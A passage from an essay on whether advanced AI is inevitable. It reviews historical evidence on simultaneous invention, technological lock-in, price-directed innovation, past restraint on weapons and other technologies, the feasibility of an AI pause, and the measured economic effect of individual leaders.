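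Mechanize gains if talented engineers believe this argument, and the essay ends by inviting them to apply for jobs. That is a reason to check the evidence, though it doesn't make the evidence wrong. Few people would dispute that some technologies depend on earlier ones, but this only rules out some orders of invention. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, replies that tools for defending computers need not come after tools for attacking them. (Drago has a commercial interest on the other side, since he co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI meant to serve individual users.) Mechanize's argument therefore rests mainly on how often separate inventors and societies converge on the same technologies.

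### How often do inventors arrive together?

Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable*, listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. They concluded that inventions are inevitable once the preconditions are in place. In one of their examples, quoted in Kelly (2010), at least six men claimed to have applied electricity to the railway. The American sociologist Robert Merton later found about 260 such cases. He proposed, in a passage quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", so a discovery made only once needs a special explanation. By 1963, scholars of every persuasion had repeatedly noticed the phenomenon, so it was itself a multiple discovery (Merton 1963). Lemley, in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, makes a similar claim about almost all significant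 new technologies.

The same lists also fit a very different conclusion, that simultaneous discovery can be common even though people miss many of the discoveries that are ready to be made. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian of science Derek de Solla Price compared discoveries to a thousand ripe apples, and scientists to a thousand blindfolded people who each reach for one at random. The number of hands on an apple then follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1, so two hands meet on about 184 of the apples, three on 61 and four on 15. These numbers are close to those in Merton's collection, which had 179 discoveries with two claimants, 51 with three and 17 with four. In Price's model, though, nobody reaches for about 368 of the apples, so more than a third of the possible discoveries are missed. The match doesn't prove that science works like this, because nobody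 knows how many discoveries were ready to be made.

The lists also exaggerate convergence when they group different things under one name. Historians have counted 23 inventors of incandescent lamps before Thomas Edison, but many of those lamps were impractical. The historian Edward Constant (1978) compared late nineteenth-century steam turbines and found great diversity among the supposed duplicates. Gustaf de Laval's turbine had a single very fast wheel, while Charles Parsons's spread the work of the steam over many stages. The Roots of Progress, a publication on the history of technology, objects to treating "Hero's engine", a steam-driven device from antiquity, as an early version of the eighteenth-century steam engine. Some apparent multiples were copies. Thomas Hancock worked out how to vulcanise rubber only after getting a sample of Charles Goodyear's.

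Other biases make convergence look rarer than it is. Once someone publishes a discovery, rivals usually stop working on it, so the record shows one discoverer where there might have been several. The chemist Henry Cavendish left many of his discoveries unpublished, and other people made them again. Patents also discourage duplication, since the second inventor normally gets nothing. After the US patent office began to disclose applications at 18 months rather than when it granted them, the number of later applications that infringed on pending ones fell by 5 to 15 per cent. Clancy describes the study that found this in *How common is independent discovery*, which collects attempts to measure how often multiples occur.

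Independent discoveries of the same thing are rare in ordinary research. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 per cent said that someone had already beaten them to their current project. If respondents were halfway through on average, the risk of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5 per cent. Hill and Stein found that 2.9 per cent of protein structures had more than one independent discoverer. At the US patent office, disputes over who had invented something first involved only about 0.02 per cent of patents.

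Clancy uses these figures to estimate how likely an idea is to remain unpublished if a researcher drops it. If there is a 2 to 3 per cent chance each year that someone else will publish it, the chance that nobody does so within twenty years is between 54 and 67 per cent. Clancy thinks a yearly chance of 10 per cent is plausible for an idea that many people can see is important, and the chance that nobody publishes it then falls to 12 per cent. Important work does attract more competitors. The structures with several discoverers received an average of 26 citations over five years, against 17 for the others. Clancy concludes that the "main trunk" of human knowledge is fairly robust but that the branches and twigs are not.

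In *How Common Is Multiple Invention*, Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology, took about 190 major inventions made between 1800 and 1970 from a Wikipedia timeline and looked for other people who had pursued the same idea. He found some for 105 of them, or 55 per cent. In 72 cases, or 38 per cent, more than one effort succeeded or came close. Potter counted a workable description as a multiple invention even if nobody could have built the thing at the time. He included the transistor because Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent on a similar idea in 1926, 22 years before Bell Labs applied for its own. He tried to exclude copies but often could not tell whether inventors had known about each other's work.

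In a later study, excerpted at length in (Roughly) Daily, Potter asked Claude, an AI model, when 166 inventions had first become possible. By its estimates, 90 per cent appeared within 50 years of when they would have been straightforward to make. Of those invented after 1900, three-quarters appeared within ten years. Potter regards these figures as an AI's best guesses. The list also cannot include inventions that everyone has missed. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) finds the results reassuring but notes that a few good ideas came very late, possibly including randomised clinical trials.

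A machine that can converse and write programs obviously belongs to the trunk, and several companies would have wanted to build one. It is less clear that people could have foreseen how important the particular route to it would be. Clancy thinks ideas are most fragile when their importance is clear only in hindsight, because few people are working on them. Drago says most people at OpenAI did not expect ChatGPT to succeed.

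### Societies and scientists out of contact

Wars offer a better test than lists, since they can stop news of a discovery from reaching the other side. During the First World War, scientific journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations going to enemy scientists fell by 85 per cent. Economists compared the titles of scientific papers and found that the two sides' topics diverged further every year until the war ended. The Cold War separated American and Soviet mathematicians for much longer. When it ended, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis took a problem that had stumped him for twenty years to a Soviet colleague and learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work on such problems. Clancy, who describes both cases, doubts that the separation harmed American mathematics much as a whole. Perhaps the most important results crossed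 the Iron Curtain anyway, or each side found them for itself.

Comparisons between whole civilisations involve much longer separations but very few cases. The Spanish, like other Europeans, learned of zero from Arabic mathematicians, who had it from India. Comparing the Aztecs with the Spanish is therefore closer to comparing two hemispheres than two of many separate experiments. The comparison is also coarse, since both societies had currency but the Aztecs' was largely cacao beans and cotton cloth.

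Barnett and colleagues list the wheel among the inventions that separate civilisations arrived at independently. Drago answers that people in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but never used them for transport, although the Maya built raised roads, one of them over sixty miles long. Historians often attribute this to a lack of animals to pull carts. Drago doubts this explanation, because people can push wheelbarrows, and the Incas had llamas but used them to carry cargo on their backs, not to pull carts.

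A determinist could still say that the conditions were not right. The Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took "so long"* sets out two conditions for any invention, technical possibility and a market. But a determinist who explains every missing invention by an unmet condition, without specifying the conditions beforehand, makes the theory impossible to refute. Drago makes this complaint about a theory whose defenders can always say that a technology will appear in a few more centuries.

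Google, Anthropic and Meta had all released models roughly comparable to GPT-4 within about a year and a half of its release. But they had not worked independently. All three relied on the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers had published in 2017, and Anthropic's founders had come from OpenAI. Their speed is therefore good evidence that no single company was indispensable once the method was public, but much weaker evidence about whether somebody else would have found the method.

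### How an early lead can settle the matter

When people working separately develop different technologies, the better one may not win in the end. The economist W. Brian Arthur showed why in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). His model applies to technologies that become more valuable as more people use them, for instance because engineers improve them with experience or because other companies make products that work with them.

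Suppose there are two designs, A and B. Half of all customers value A at 10 and B at 8, and the other half value A at 8 and B at 10. Each previous buyer adds 0.1 to a design's value for everyone. Customers arrive in random order. At first they all buy their favourite, so the gap in sales between A and B randomly grows or shrinks by one with each purchase. But once A is 21 buyers ahead, its lead is worth 2.1, which outweighs the 2-point preference of the customers who favour B. From then on everybody buys A. If B gets 21 ahead first, everybody buys B.

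One of the two designs is certain to take over eventually, after 441 customers on average, and each has an even chance of doing so. An observer who knew everything about the designs and the customers could therefore predict that one design would take over, but not which. If popularity didn't make a design more attractive, the two would keep moving towards equal shares.

The winner may also be the worse choice in the long run. In another of Arthur's examples, everyone has the same tastes and the value of each design depends on how many people have already adopted it:

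| Previous adopters | 0 | 30 | 60 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Value of A** | 10 | 13 | 16 | 20 |
| **Value of B** | 4 | 13 | 22 | 34 |

The first customer chooses A because it is worth 10 to them and B is worth only 4. That choice makes A worth even more to the second customer, so nobody ever tries B, although B would have been worth far more than A after a hundred adopters.

The most famous supposed case is the QWERTY keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David argued that the layout dates from early typewriters whose type bars tended to jam. Typists learned it because offices had the machines, and offices bought the machines because typists knew the layout. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936. David cited US Navy experiments suggesting that its extra speed would repay the cost of retraining a typist within ten days, yet hardly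 anyone switched.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They tracked down the Navy's report and found that it had not compared the keyboards on equal terms and that Dvorak had probably been involved. In a better-controlled government study from 1956, typists needed more than 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to type as fast on the Dvorak keyboard as they had on their old one. Liebowitz and Margolis also pointed out that many typewriters had competed in the early years, and that the owner of a much better technology has reason to pay early users to adopt it.

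They made a strong case that QWERTY isn't much worse than Dvorak's layout, but they didn't show that QWERTY had to win. If two layouts are about equally good, an accident could easily decide between them, and nobody would have much reason to reverse it. So path dependence in AI is most plausible between designs of similar merit, and less plausible where one is clearly better from the start.

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that research ideas often succeed because they suit the chips and software available at the time. Neural networks became successful after researchers ran them on graphics chips, which manufacturers had developed largely for video games. Other approaches might have done better on other chips, but few people will design a chip for a method that hasn't yet been shown to work.

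### Running the same market eight times

Kelly concedes in an earlier essay, *Progression of the Inevitable*, that convincing proof of inevitability would require running history more than once and getting the same result. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts ran roughly this test on a small market in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006).

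The researchers recruited 14,341 people online for two experiments. Visitors to a website could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download any they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly divided the rest into eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every world began with the same songs, no downloads and the same kind of people. Any differences between the worlds, beyond chance variation in who joined them, therefore had to come from visitors influencing one another.

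Downloads by people who saw no counts measured each song's quality. In the other worlds, popular songs became more popular and unpopular ones less so, and the hits differed between worlds. Both effects were stronger in the second experiment, where the website listed songs in order of popularity. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but those in between could finish almost anywhere. One song that ranked 26th for quality came first in one world and 40th in another. A song among the five best had only about an even chance of finishing in the top five.

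In a 2008 follow-up study, Salganik and Watts secretly reversed the counts, so that the least popular songs looked like the most popular. Many songs then kept their false rank, although the very best gradually recovered.

Different songs could easily have become popular, since people choose songs partly because others like them, and nobody can prove a listener wrong. But engineers can measure whether a jet engine works. AI probably falls between the two. Developers can test a model on mathematics problems, but they can't as easily measure whether an assistant should act like a colleague, a search engine or a friend, and customers may grow used to whichever kind they used first.

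### Turning invention with prices

Accidents are not the only thing that can change the course of invention. In *Directed Technical Change* (2002), the economist Daron Acemoglu modelled inventors who go where the profits are. Suppose they can develop tools either for skilled workers or for unskilled ones. If skilled workers are scarce, what they produce is expensive, and this makes tools for them more profitable. On the other hand, fewer people will buy the tools. Acemoglu found that, for a given state of technology, the relative profit from inventing for skilled workers is proportional to

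(*H*/*L*)^((σ − 1)/σ)

where *H*/*L* is the ratio of skilled to unskilled workers and σ measures how easily employers can substitute one kind for the other. If σ is 2, a fourfold rise in the ratio doubles the relative profit, so inventors turn towards skilled workers as they become more numerous. If σ is one half, the same rise cuts the relative profit to a quarter. Inventors in the model are as driven by profit as any determinist could wish, but what they invent still depends on things that governments influence, such as how many people go to university.

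The best measurements of such effects come from energy. David Popp's *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (2002) studied American patents from 1970 to 1994. When energy prices rose by 10 per cent, the share of patents going to energy technologies eventually rose by about 3.5 per cent, and more than half of that increase came within five years. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (2016), by Philippe Aghion, Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, found larger effects in the car industry. A 10 per cent rise in fuel prices, including tax, went with about 10 per cent more patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars and about 6 per cent fewer on combustion engines.

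Aghion and colleagues also found path dependence inside companies, as firms with many combustion patents tended to keep producing them. Their simulations suggested that clean technology could overtake dirty technology within about 15 years if fuel prices rose by 40 per cent. That is a large rise, but well within the range of existing European fuel taxes.

Drago's main counterexample to Barnett and colleagues is also about energy. He argues that fossil fuels once had no good substitute, but governments and investors supported renewable energy while it could not compete, and it became cheaper as manufacturers gained experience. He puts renewables at close to half of all electricity production, but the think tank Ember put their share at about a third in 2024. Close to half is roughly their share of the world's generating capacity at the end of that year, according to the International Renewable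 Energy Agency. The example is still good, because buyers wanted cheap power and policy changed which technology could supply it. Barnett and colleagues could fairly reply that it shows people choosing between substitutes, which they accept is possible.

Employers choosing between AI that replaces workers and AI that assists them compare the costs, which depend partly on tax. Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020) that the United States taxed labour at 25.5 to 33.5 per cent, but equipment and software at about 5 per cent after a reform in 2017. Some of automation's apparent natural advantage may therefore be a tax advantage. But changing the tax would matter much less if machines became far cheaper than workers, and Barnett and colleagues expect AI that replaces people to be far more competitive in the long run.

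Drago hopes that assistive AI will improve faster because more people will buy it and its makers will learn more quickly from their customers. He admits that both his vision and Mechanize's are speculative. He also fears a point of no return, since people who have lost their jobs to automation can no longer pay for tools to help them work. In Arthur's terms, automation would then have a lead that later customers could not reverse.

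### Whether, when, in what form, and under whose control

"Would we have got the same AI anyway?" combines at least four questions. Barnett and colleagues' case is strongest on whether capable AI would have been built at all. Its value was easy to see, at least in general terms, and there were many well-funded potential inventors. Clancy's and Potter's evidence suggests that several people usually pursue inventions of that kind. One inventor's absence could have prevented capable AI only if their idea looked unpromising to everybody else, and even then other methods might have worked.

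The timing is less certain. Drago lists three decisions that he thinks sped up AI: Google published the transformer, donors pledged a billion dollars to OpenAI as a non-profit without expecting a return, and OpenAI released ChatGPT. He believes choices like these brought general intelligence decades closer. That is hard to reconcile with Barnett and colleagues' claim that the computing power for GPT-4 only became available around 2020, though more cautious decisions could still have delayed AI by years. Even by Potter's estimates, a quarter of inventions since 1900 came more than ten years after they could easily have been made. Ten years is a long delay in AI, since AlexNet, the image-recognition program that drew attention to neural networks in 2012, came only ten years before ChatGPT.

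A delay can matter even if the technology is certain to arrive, because it changes what else is ready when it does. Some critics of the essay hope societies will use the time to develop better ways of making decisions together, so that they become more able to choose between technologies. Others answer that this could take a century or more, and that the pace of AI development may allow only decades.

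The form AI takes seems less inevitable than its existence, because early leads, chance and prices have most effect on its form. The details could vary more than the broad features. Chat assistants could probably have been designed in many ways, but there is much less room for variation in whether AI will mostly replace people. We can't tell from history or Arthur's model whether the advantage of full automation will be large enough to outweigh everything else.

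A determinist can accept most of this. In *Water Above the Ocean*, Keller calls himself a determinist and believes Britain was bound to lose its empire, but he points out that how each country became independent made an enormous difference. Canada and Australia separated from Britain gradually, while millions of people were displaced and hundreds of thousands died when India became independent. Keller expects the route to a highly automated economy to matter in the same way, and thinks the transition will go better if liberal democracies control the technology.

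Simultaneous invention gives the least support to inevitability when it comes to who controls a technology. Had Bell never lived, Americans would probably still have had a telephone in the 1870s, and Gray's would have worked much like his. But Western Union owned the rights to Gray's invention, and it spent millions of dollars, as did Bell's company, in a fight over who could use it. Bell's side won in 1879, and his company and its successors dominated American telephony for most of the following century.

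## Have societies held back technologies that offered an advantage?

Barnett and colleagues accept that people sometimes reject a technology. Nuclear power has barely grown in the United States for decades, and nobody is cloning human beings. But Barnett and colleagues think such cases prove little. They count restraint as evidence only if the technology would give its adopters a large and quick advantage and has no good substitute.

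Nuclear power offered little advantage over coal, gas and dams, which produce electricity at a similar cost. Cloning has been feasible for only about one generation, and even a perfected technique would take decades, if not centuries, to give a country an edge. Nuclear weapons did offer a clear advantage, since nothing else is nearly as destructive, and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop them. Barnett and colleagues describe other attempts at restriction that failed. Catholic monarchs censored the printing press but could not stop Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. The United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s, but gave up within five years as the software spread over the internet.

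The test sensibly excludes easy examples, but it is harder to apply than it looks. Governments can disagree about how large an advantage is, and a substitute may appear only after they have restricted the original technology.

### Weapons that most states gave up

Nuclear weapons are the determinists' best case. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Four countries had them then, and nine have them now: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. About thirty states have at least explored getting them, and most of those stopped. Sweden abandoned a serious programme in the 1960s, and South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and let inspectors check their reactors. India, Pakistan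 and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. States have sometimes used force to keep others from acquiring the weapons, as when Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and the United States bombed Iranian enrichment plants in 2025.

Determinists are right that nobody prevented the invention of the bomb, and only South Africa has given up nuclear weapons it built itself. Yet the bomb, despite its unmatched power, spread to far fewer countries than Kennedy feared. Determinists could reply, correctly, that West Germany, Japan and South Korea had a substitute, because the United States had promised to defend them. But the United States supplied this substitute partly to keep its allies from building bombs.

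Restraint was weaker for biological weapons. President Nixon renounced them in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned their development, production and stockpiling. Almost every country has now joined. The Soviet Union signed at once and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Russia did not admit the leak until 1992.

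The convention had no inspectors who could have caught this, and an attempt to add verification failed in 2001. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet programme, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too, until he visited their former sites in 1991. The two countries were in something like the assurance game, but neither had a way to reassure the other.

The United States gave up weapons that its main rival considered valuable. The Soviet Union put an enormous secret effort into germ weapons even though it also had nuclear weapons. That weakens an objection a determinist may raise, that the United States gave up little because germs are slow and hard to aim and it had nuclear weapons anyway. The ban has also made germ weapons shameful enough that no government openly defends having them.

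The ban on blinding lasers has held better, but it required armies to give up less. In 1995 governments agreed to prohibit laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, although American and Chinese manufacturers had already developed portable models. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, attribute the ban's success partly to its narrow scope. Armies may still use "dazzlers", which blind people temporarily and have much the same effect on the battlefield. The ban is an example of restraint, but it doesn't pass the determinists' test because armies gave up little military advantage.

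### Chemicals and embryos

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited CFC production, and later amendments brought it almost to zero, by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 elsewhere. Every member of the United Nations has ratified the protocol. Countries that joined restricted trade with those that stayed out, and rich countries helped poorer ones pay for the change. In 2018 scientists detected new emissions of one of the banned chemicals. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions soon fell again.

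CFCs may pass the test even though they eventually had substitutes, because in 1987 industry did not yet have good ones for many uses. DuPont, the largest producer, cut back its search for alternatives in the early 1980s, when regulation looked unlikely, and stepped it up again when regulation looked likely. As with Popp's energy patents, a change in what was profitable changed what people invented. Excluding every technology that eventually had a substitute would therefore also exclude cases in which restraint led people to develop the substitute.

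Editing the genes of human embryos is a more recent case. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had altered in an attempt to protect them from HIV. Scientists in China and abroad condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. By the end of 2025 nobody else had announced such a birth, though several American start-ups had said they were working towards editing embryos. Parents who carry a genetic disease can usually screen embryos instead, and any advantage to a country would take a generation to appear. A determinist would therefore group embryo editing with cloning and say it is too early to conclude that societies have held it back.

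Under the strict test, lasers and embryo editing do not count, and CFCs count only in part. Nuclear weapons are the strongest example, and biological weapons are a clearly weaker one. In both cases, states limited how many others acquired a dangerous technology, but a permanent halt to more capable AI would require the whole world to decline to build it in the first place.

### How strong was the temptation?

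Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, thinks societies hold back advantageous technologies much more often than people suppose. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she listed technologies that she guessed were valuable but that people had pursued slowly out of concern about safety or ethics, including fracking, geoengineering, genetically modified food and much medical research. For example, American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, though strep A kills about 500,000 people a year. She concluded that people make real choices about technology and that the economic forces acting on them are "feebler than commonly thought".

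She also pointed to the slow development of penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but no one made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although about 300,000 Americans a year were dying of bacterial illnesses. The delay is evidence that a huge benefit doesn't automatically attract effort, but not evidence of restraint, since nobody had decided to leave penicillin alone.

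AI Impacts then studied three technologies in more depth. The first was geoengineering, here meaning cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, by AI Impacts, put its possible benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and its cost at about a thousandth of that. The second was nuclear power, which some countries have restricted at a cost of tens of billions of dollars a year. According to AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, a person in 1978 would have been surprised to learn that the United States would build no new nuclear plants until 2023. The third was the human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have made COVID-19 vaccines available more than a month earlier, but no company ran one until regulators had approved several vaccines.

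AI Impacts found that social norms did much to hold back technologies, especially when regulators backed the norms. Regulators get blamed for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something useful. Holding back a technology also created reasons to keep holding it back. Because companies built few nuclear plants, they did not learn to build them more cheaply, and the high cost became another reason not to build. Opponents of geoengineering experiments said that nobody had shown geoengineering to be safe, but that was partly because opponents had stopped the experiments.

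The most serious criticism of this work comes from AI Impacts itself, which doubts whether any particular actor was strongly tempted. A country that cooled the planet would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with everyone else. A vaccine maker could not have collected the value of the lives it saved by finishing a month early. In such cases self-interest favours holding back. AI companies can charge their customers, so they are tempted much more directly. This difference weakens the comparison with AI, but the comparison is still useful because some of the value lost by holding back would have been easy to collect. Switching from coal to nuclear power, for example, could have saved American producers and their customers a great deal of money.

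The evidence is also thin. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists many candidates, but the group had investigated only these three. Those it had not investigated included CFCs, human genetic engineering and weapons. Miles Brundage, who then worked on policy at OpenAI, objected in a comment on Grace's essay that the things she called "slowing down AI" were very different from one another. Moving researchers into safety work is much easier than restricting access to computing power, so we may learn little about one from a precedent for the other.

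### Conditions that recur

Any list of successes exaggerates how often restraint works. Scharre and Lamberth say that arms control is the exception, and that its success depends on whether states want it and whether it is feasible. States want it when they find a weapon more horrible than useful. Nuclear weapons cause more suffering than poison gas, but states have been far more willing to give up gas because it wins fewer battles. Agreements tend to be feasible when the rule is simple, few states need to take part, and there is some way to see whether the others are complying. Whether an agreement is legally binding seems to matter little. In wartime, fear of retaliation in kind matters much more. Nazi Germany murdered people with gas on a vast scale but did not use it against powers that could retaliate.

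The table sets the five cases and frontier AI against six conditions. The entries are rough judgements.

| | Few producers | Visible activity | Weak military value | Substitutes | Shared fear | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear weapons** | Yes | Mostly | No | Allies' protection | Yes | Strong |
| **Biological weapons** | Partly | No | Disputed | Nuclear weapons, for some | Yes | Weak |
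| **CFCs** | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes, in time | Yes | Trade limits |
| **Blinding lasers** | Partly | Partly | Yes | Dazzlers | Partly | Weak |
| **Embryo editing** | No | Partly | Yes | Embryo screening | Mostly | Prison, in some countries |
| **Frontier AI, 2026** | Yes | Training, mostly | No | Existing AI, partly | Divided | Few |

Restraint is possible even when some of the conditions that favor it are missing. Penalties for blinding lasers were weak, but armies had little reason to cheat. Nuclear weapons had enormous military value, but building them required large plants that inspectors could find, and the penalties were heavy. The worst cheating involved biological weapons, which had neither visible production nor strong penalties. If AI has great military value, restraining it would therefore most require the visible production and heavy penalties that applied to nuclear weapons.

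### Frontier AI against the conditions

There are still few frontier AI developers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI train frontier models in the United States, and a handful of Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, are close behind. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (not the Barnett who co-founded Mechanize) notes that the United States and China lead in both AI and world politics, so an agreement could start with two governments. Restricting only the most capable models would be much narrower than the general ban on military AI that Scharre and Lamberth discussed in 2022. They considered AI too widespread for such a ban, which would cover many uses that need only modest software.

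Training them is also hard to hide at present. Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, reports that a small number of factories make nearly all advanced AI chips and that most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres. Satellite images and electricity records can help locate these, but finding a building doesn't reveal what its chips are doing. AI Impacts points out that a data centre training a new model may look much like one updating a search engine, whereas a half-built nuclear plant is unmistakable.

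This visibility may not last. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, and estimates cited by Peter Barnett suggest that better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A model that needs 100,000 chips today would need only 100 of the same chips in a little over six years at the slow rate, or in less than two at the fast rate. Running a finished model already takes only a few chips, and the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive. Although training a model is a little like enriching uranium, the finished model is easy to copy, more like the encryption software that the United States failed to contain.

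Perceived military value is the greatest obstacle to holding back AI. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, say that the United States and China are investing so heavily because AI could greatly increase a state's power. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) takes seriously the possibility that rivals would start a war to stop America from gaining a decisive advantage through AI, though it cites a researcher who thinks such an advantage unlikely. Governments act on what they believe, so belief in such an advantage can block an agreement even if the belief is wrong.

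Armed forces already use AI in war. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) cites an investigation into an American missile strike on an Iranian school in February 2026. The investigation found that the Pentagon's AI targeting platform had probably relied on old data that classified the school as a military compound. Iranian authorities counted 168 dead. Such events could make military AI seem more horrible, but they also show how much armed forces now rely on it.

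More advanced AI has only partial substitutes. Governments could ban the training of more capable models and let people keep using today's, much as the ban on blinding lasers let armies keep their dazzlers. This would preserve many of the benefits people already enjoy. But it would not satisfy a government that wants AI to automate its research or defeat a rival's army. Barnett and colleagues would say that nothing short of full automation can substitute for it.

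Fear of AI is widespread, but unlike with ozone loss, people fear different things. Many researchers fear a catastrophe, while some people in government and industry are more afraid of losing the race. Even a shared fear may not be enough to make countries hold back. In 1946, a year after Hiroshima, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected it, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the controls were working. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that researchers have drawn the lesson for AI that rivals won't regard a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

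No treaty penalises a country or company for training too powerful a model, and arms control more broadly has weakened. Wan and colleagues examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. Seventeen new agreements with independent verification appeared in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a successor. The scarcity of recent agreements doesn't make verification impossible, since the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections when they deeply distrusted each other.

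Frontier AI therefore has some of the conditions that made nuclear restraint possible, but it lacks the penalties and is likely to become less visible. That makes restraint difficult in 2026 and probably harder later, but the historical cases don't show that it is impossible.

### What is a delay worth?

Barnett and colleagues concede that societies can delay a technology, but say they cannot forgo one that offers overwhelming advantages. Matthew Barnett gave delay more weight in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), where he estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance that laws with no fixed end date would hold back the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years. He gave this estimate even though he thought such a pause would probably do more harm than good.

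How much a delay achieves depends on the kind of danger. If a technology carries a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe in every year that it exists, delaying it by twenty years spares people a total risk of about 18 per cent, even if it eventually arrives. Nuclear proliferation is roughly like this, because in each year with fewer nuclear states there are fewer ways for a nuclear war to start. If the danger instead comes all at once, when someone first switches on a system that people can't control, a twenty-year delay only postpones it unless people use the time to make that moment safer.

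Even a short pause can be useful. In 1974 biologists stopped certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They met at Asilomar in California the following year to agree on precautions, and then resumed the work. *Demonstrating Restraint* similarly argues that rival states might only need assurance that America will hold back until their strategic situation changes.

Long delays are harder to maintain. Matthew Barnett noted that the price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945. If a ban made chips eleven times as expensive, continued progress would cancel the increase in seven to ten years. Governments would then have to monitor ever smaller computers, which he feared would lead to a global police state. A delay would also postpone any cures and wealth that AI might bring. If chips kept improving during a pause, AI could advance very suddenly when the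 pause ended.

That prospect might also make governments reluctant to end the pause. In 2011, after the Fukushima accident, Germany suspended its older nuclear plants for three months, and the suspension became part of a complete phase-out. An AI pause would be harder to enforce if it started after someone had trained a dangerous model. Peter Barnett argues that a government could not prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy, so they would have to monitor every computer that could run one.

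## How much can one leader or one company change?

Governments achieved most of this restraint by acting together. It is harder to tell how much one leader or one company can change alone, because leaders often lose their jobs when other things are changing too. If voters remove a president during a recession and the economy then recovers, the new president may have had nothing to do with it.

### When a leader dies in office

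In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied national leaders who died in office from illness or accident. The timing of such deaths doesn't depend on the economy, so an unusual change in growth afterwards probably comes from the change of leader. They found 57 of these deaths since the Second World War with enough economic data, and compared each country's growth before and after.

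They could not simply ask whether growth rose, since the death of a bad leader should raise it and the death of a good one should lower it. Instead they asked whether growth changed by more than usual in either direction. Suppose a country's growth each year is whatever its leader contributes plus random ups and downs with variance σ². Then the average over the *T* years after a death will differ from the average over the *T* years before it, and the variance of that difference is

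2σ²/*T* + 2λ²(1 − ρ)

where λ² is the variance in what leaders contribute and ρ is the correlation between one leader's contribution and the next one's. If all leaders contribute the same, λ² is zero and only the first term remains.

Jones and Olken estimated that a one-standard-deviation difference in a leader's quality changes a country's growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year. Over ten years, that would make an economy about 16 per cent larger than it would otherwise have been. They found this effect in autocracies but could not detect one in democracies.

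Democratic leaders may still have power. If a leader and a successor come from the same party and answer to the same voters, ρ may be close to 1, which makes the second term of the formula almost zero however powerful the office is. The method measures how much leaders differ from the people who replace them, so it is a fairly direct test of whether an outcome would stay much the same under a different leader. Institutions affect the result both by limiting what leaders can do and by deciding who can become one.

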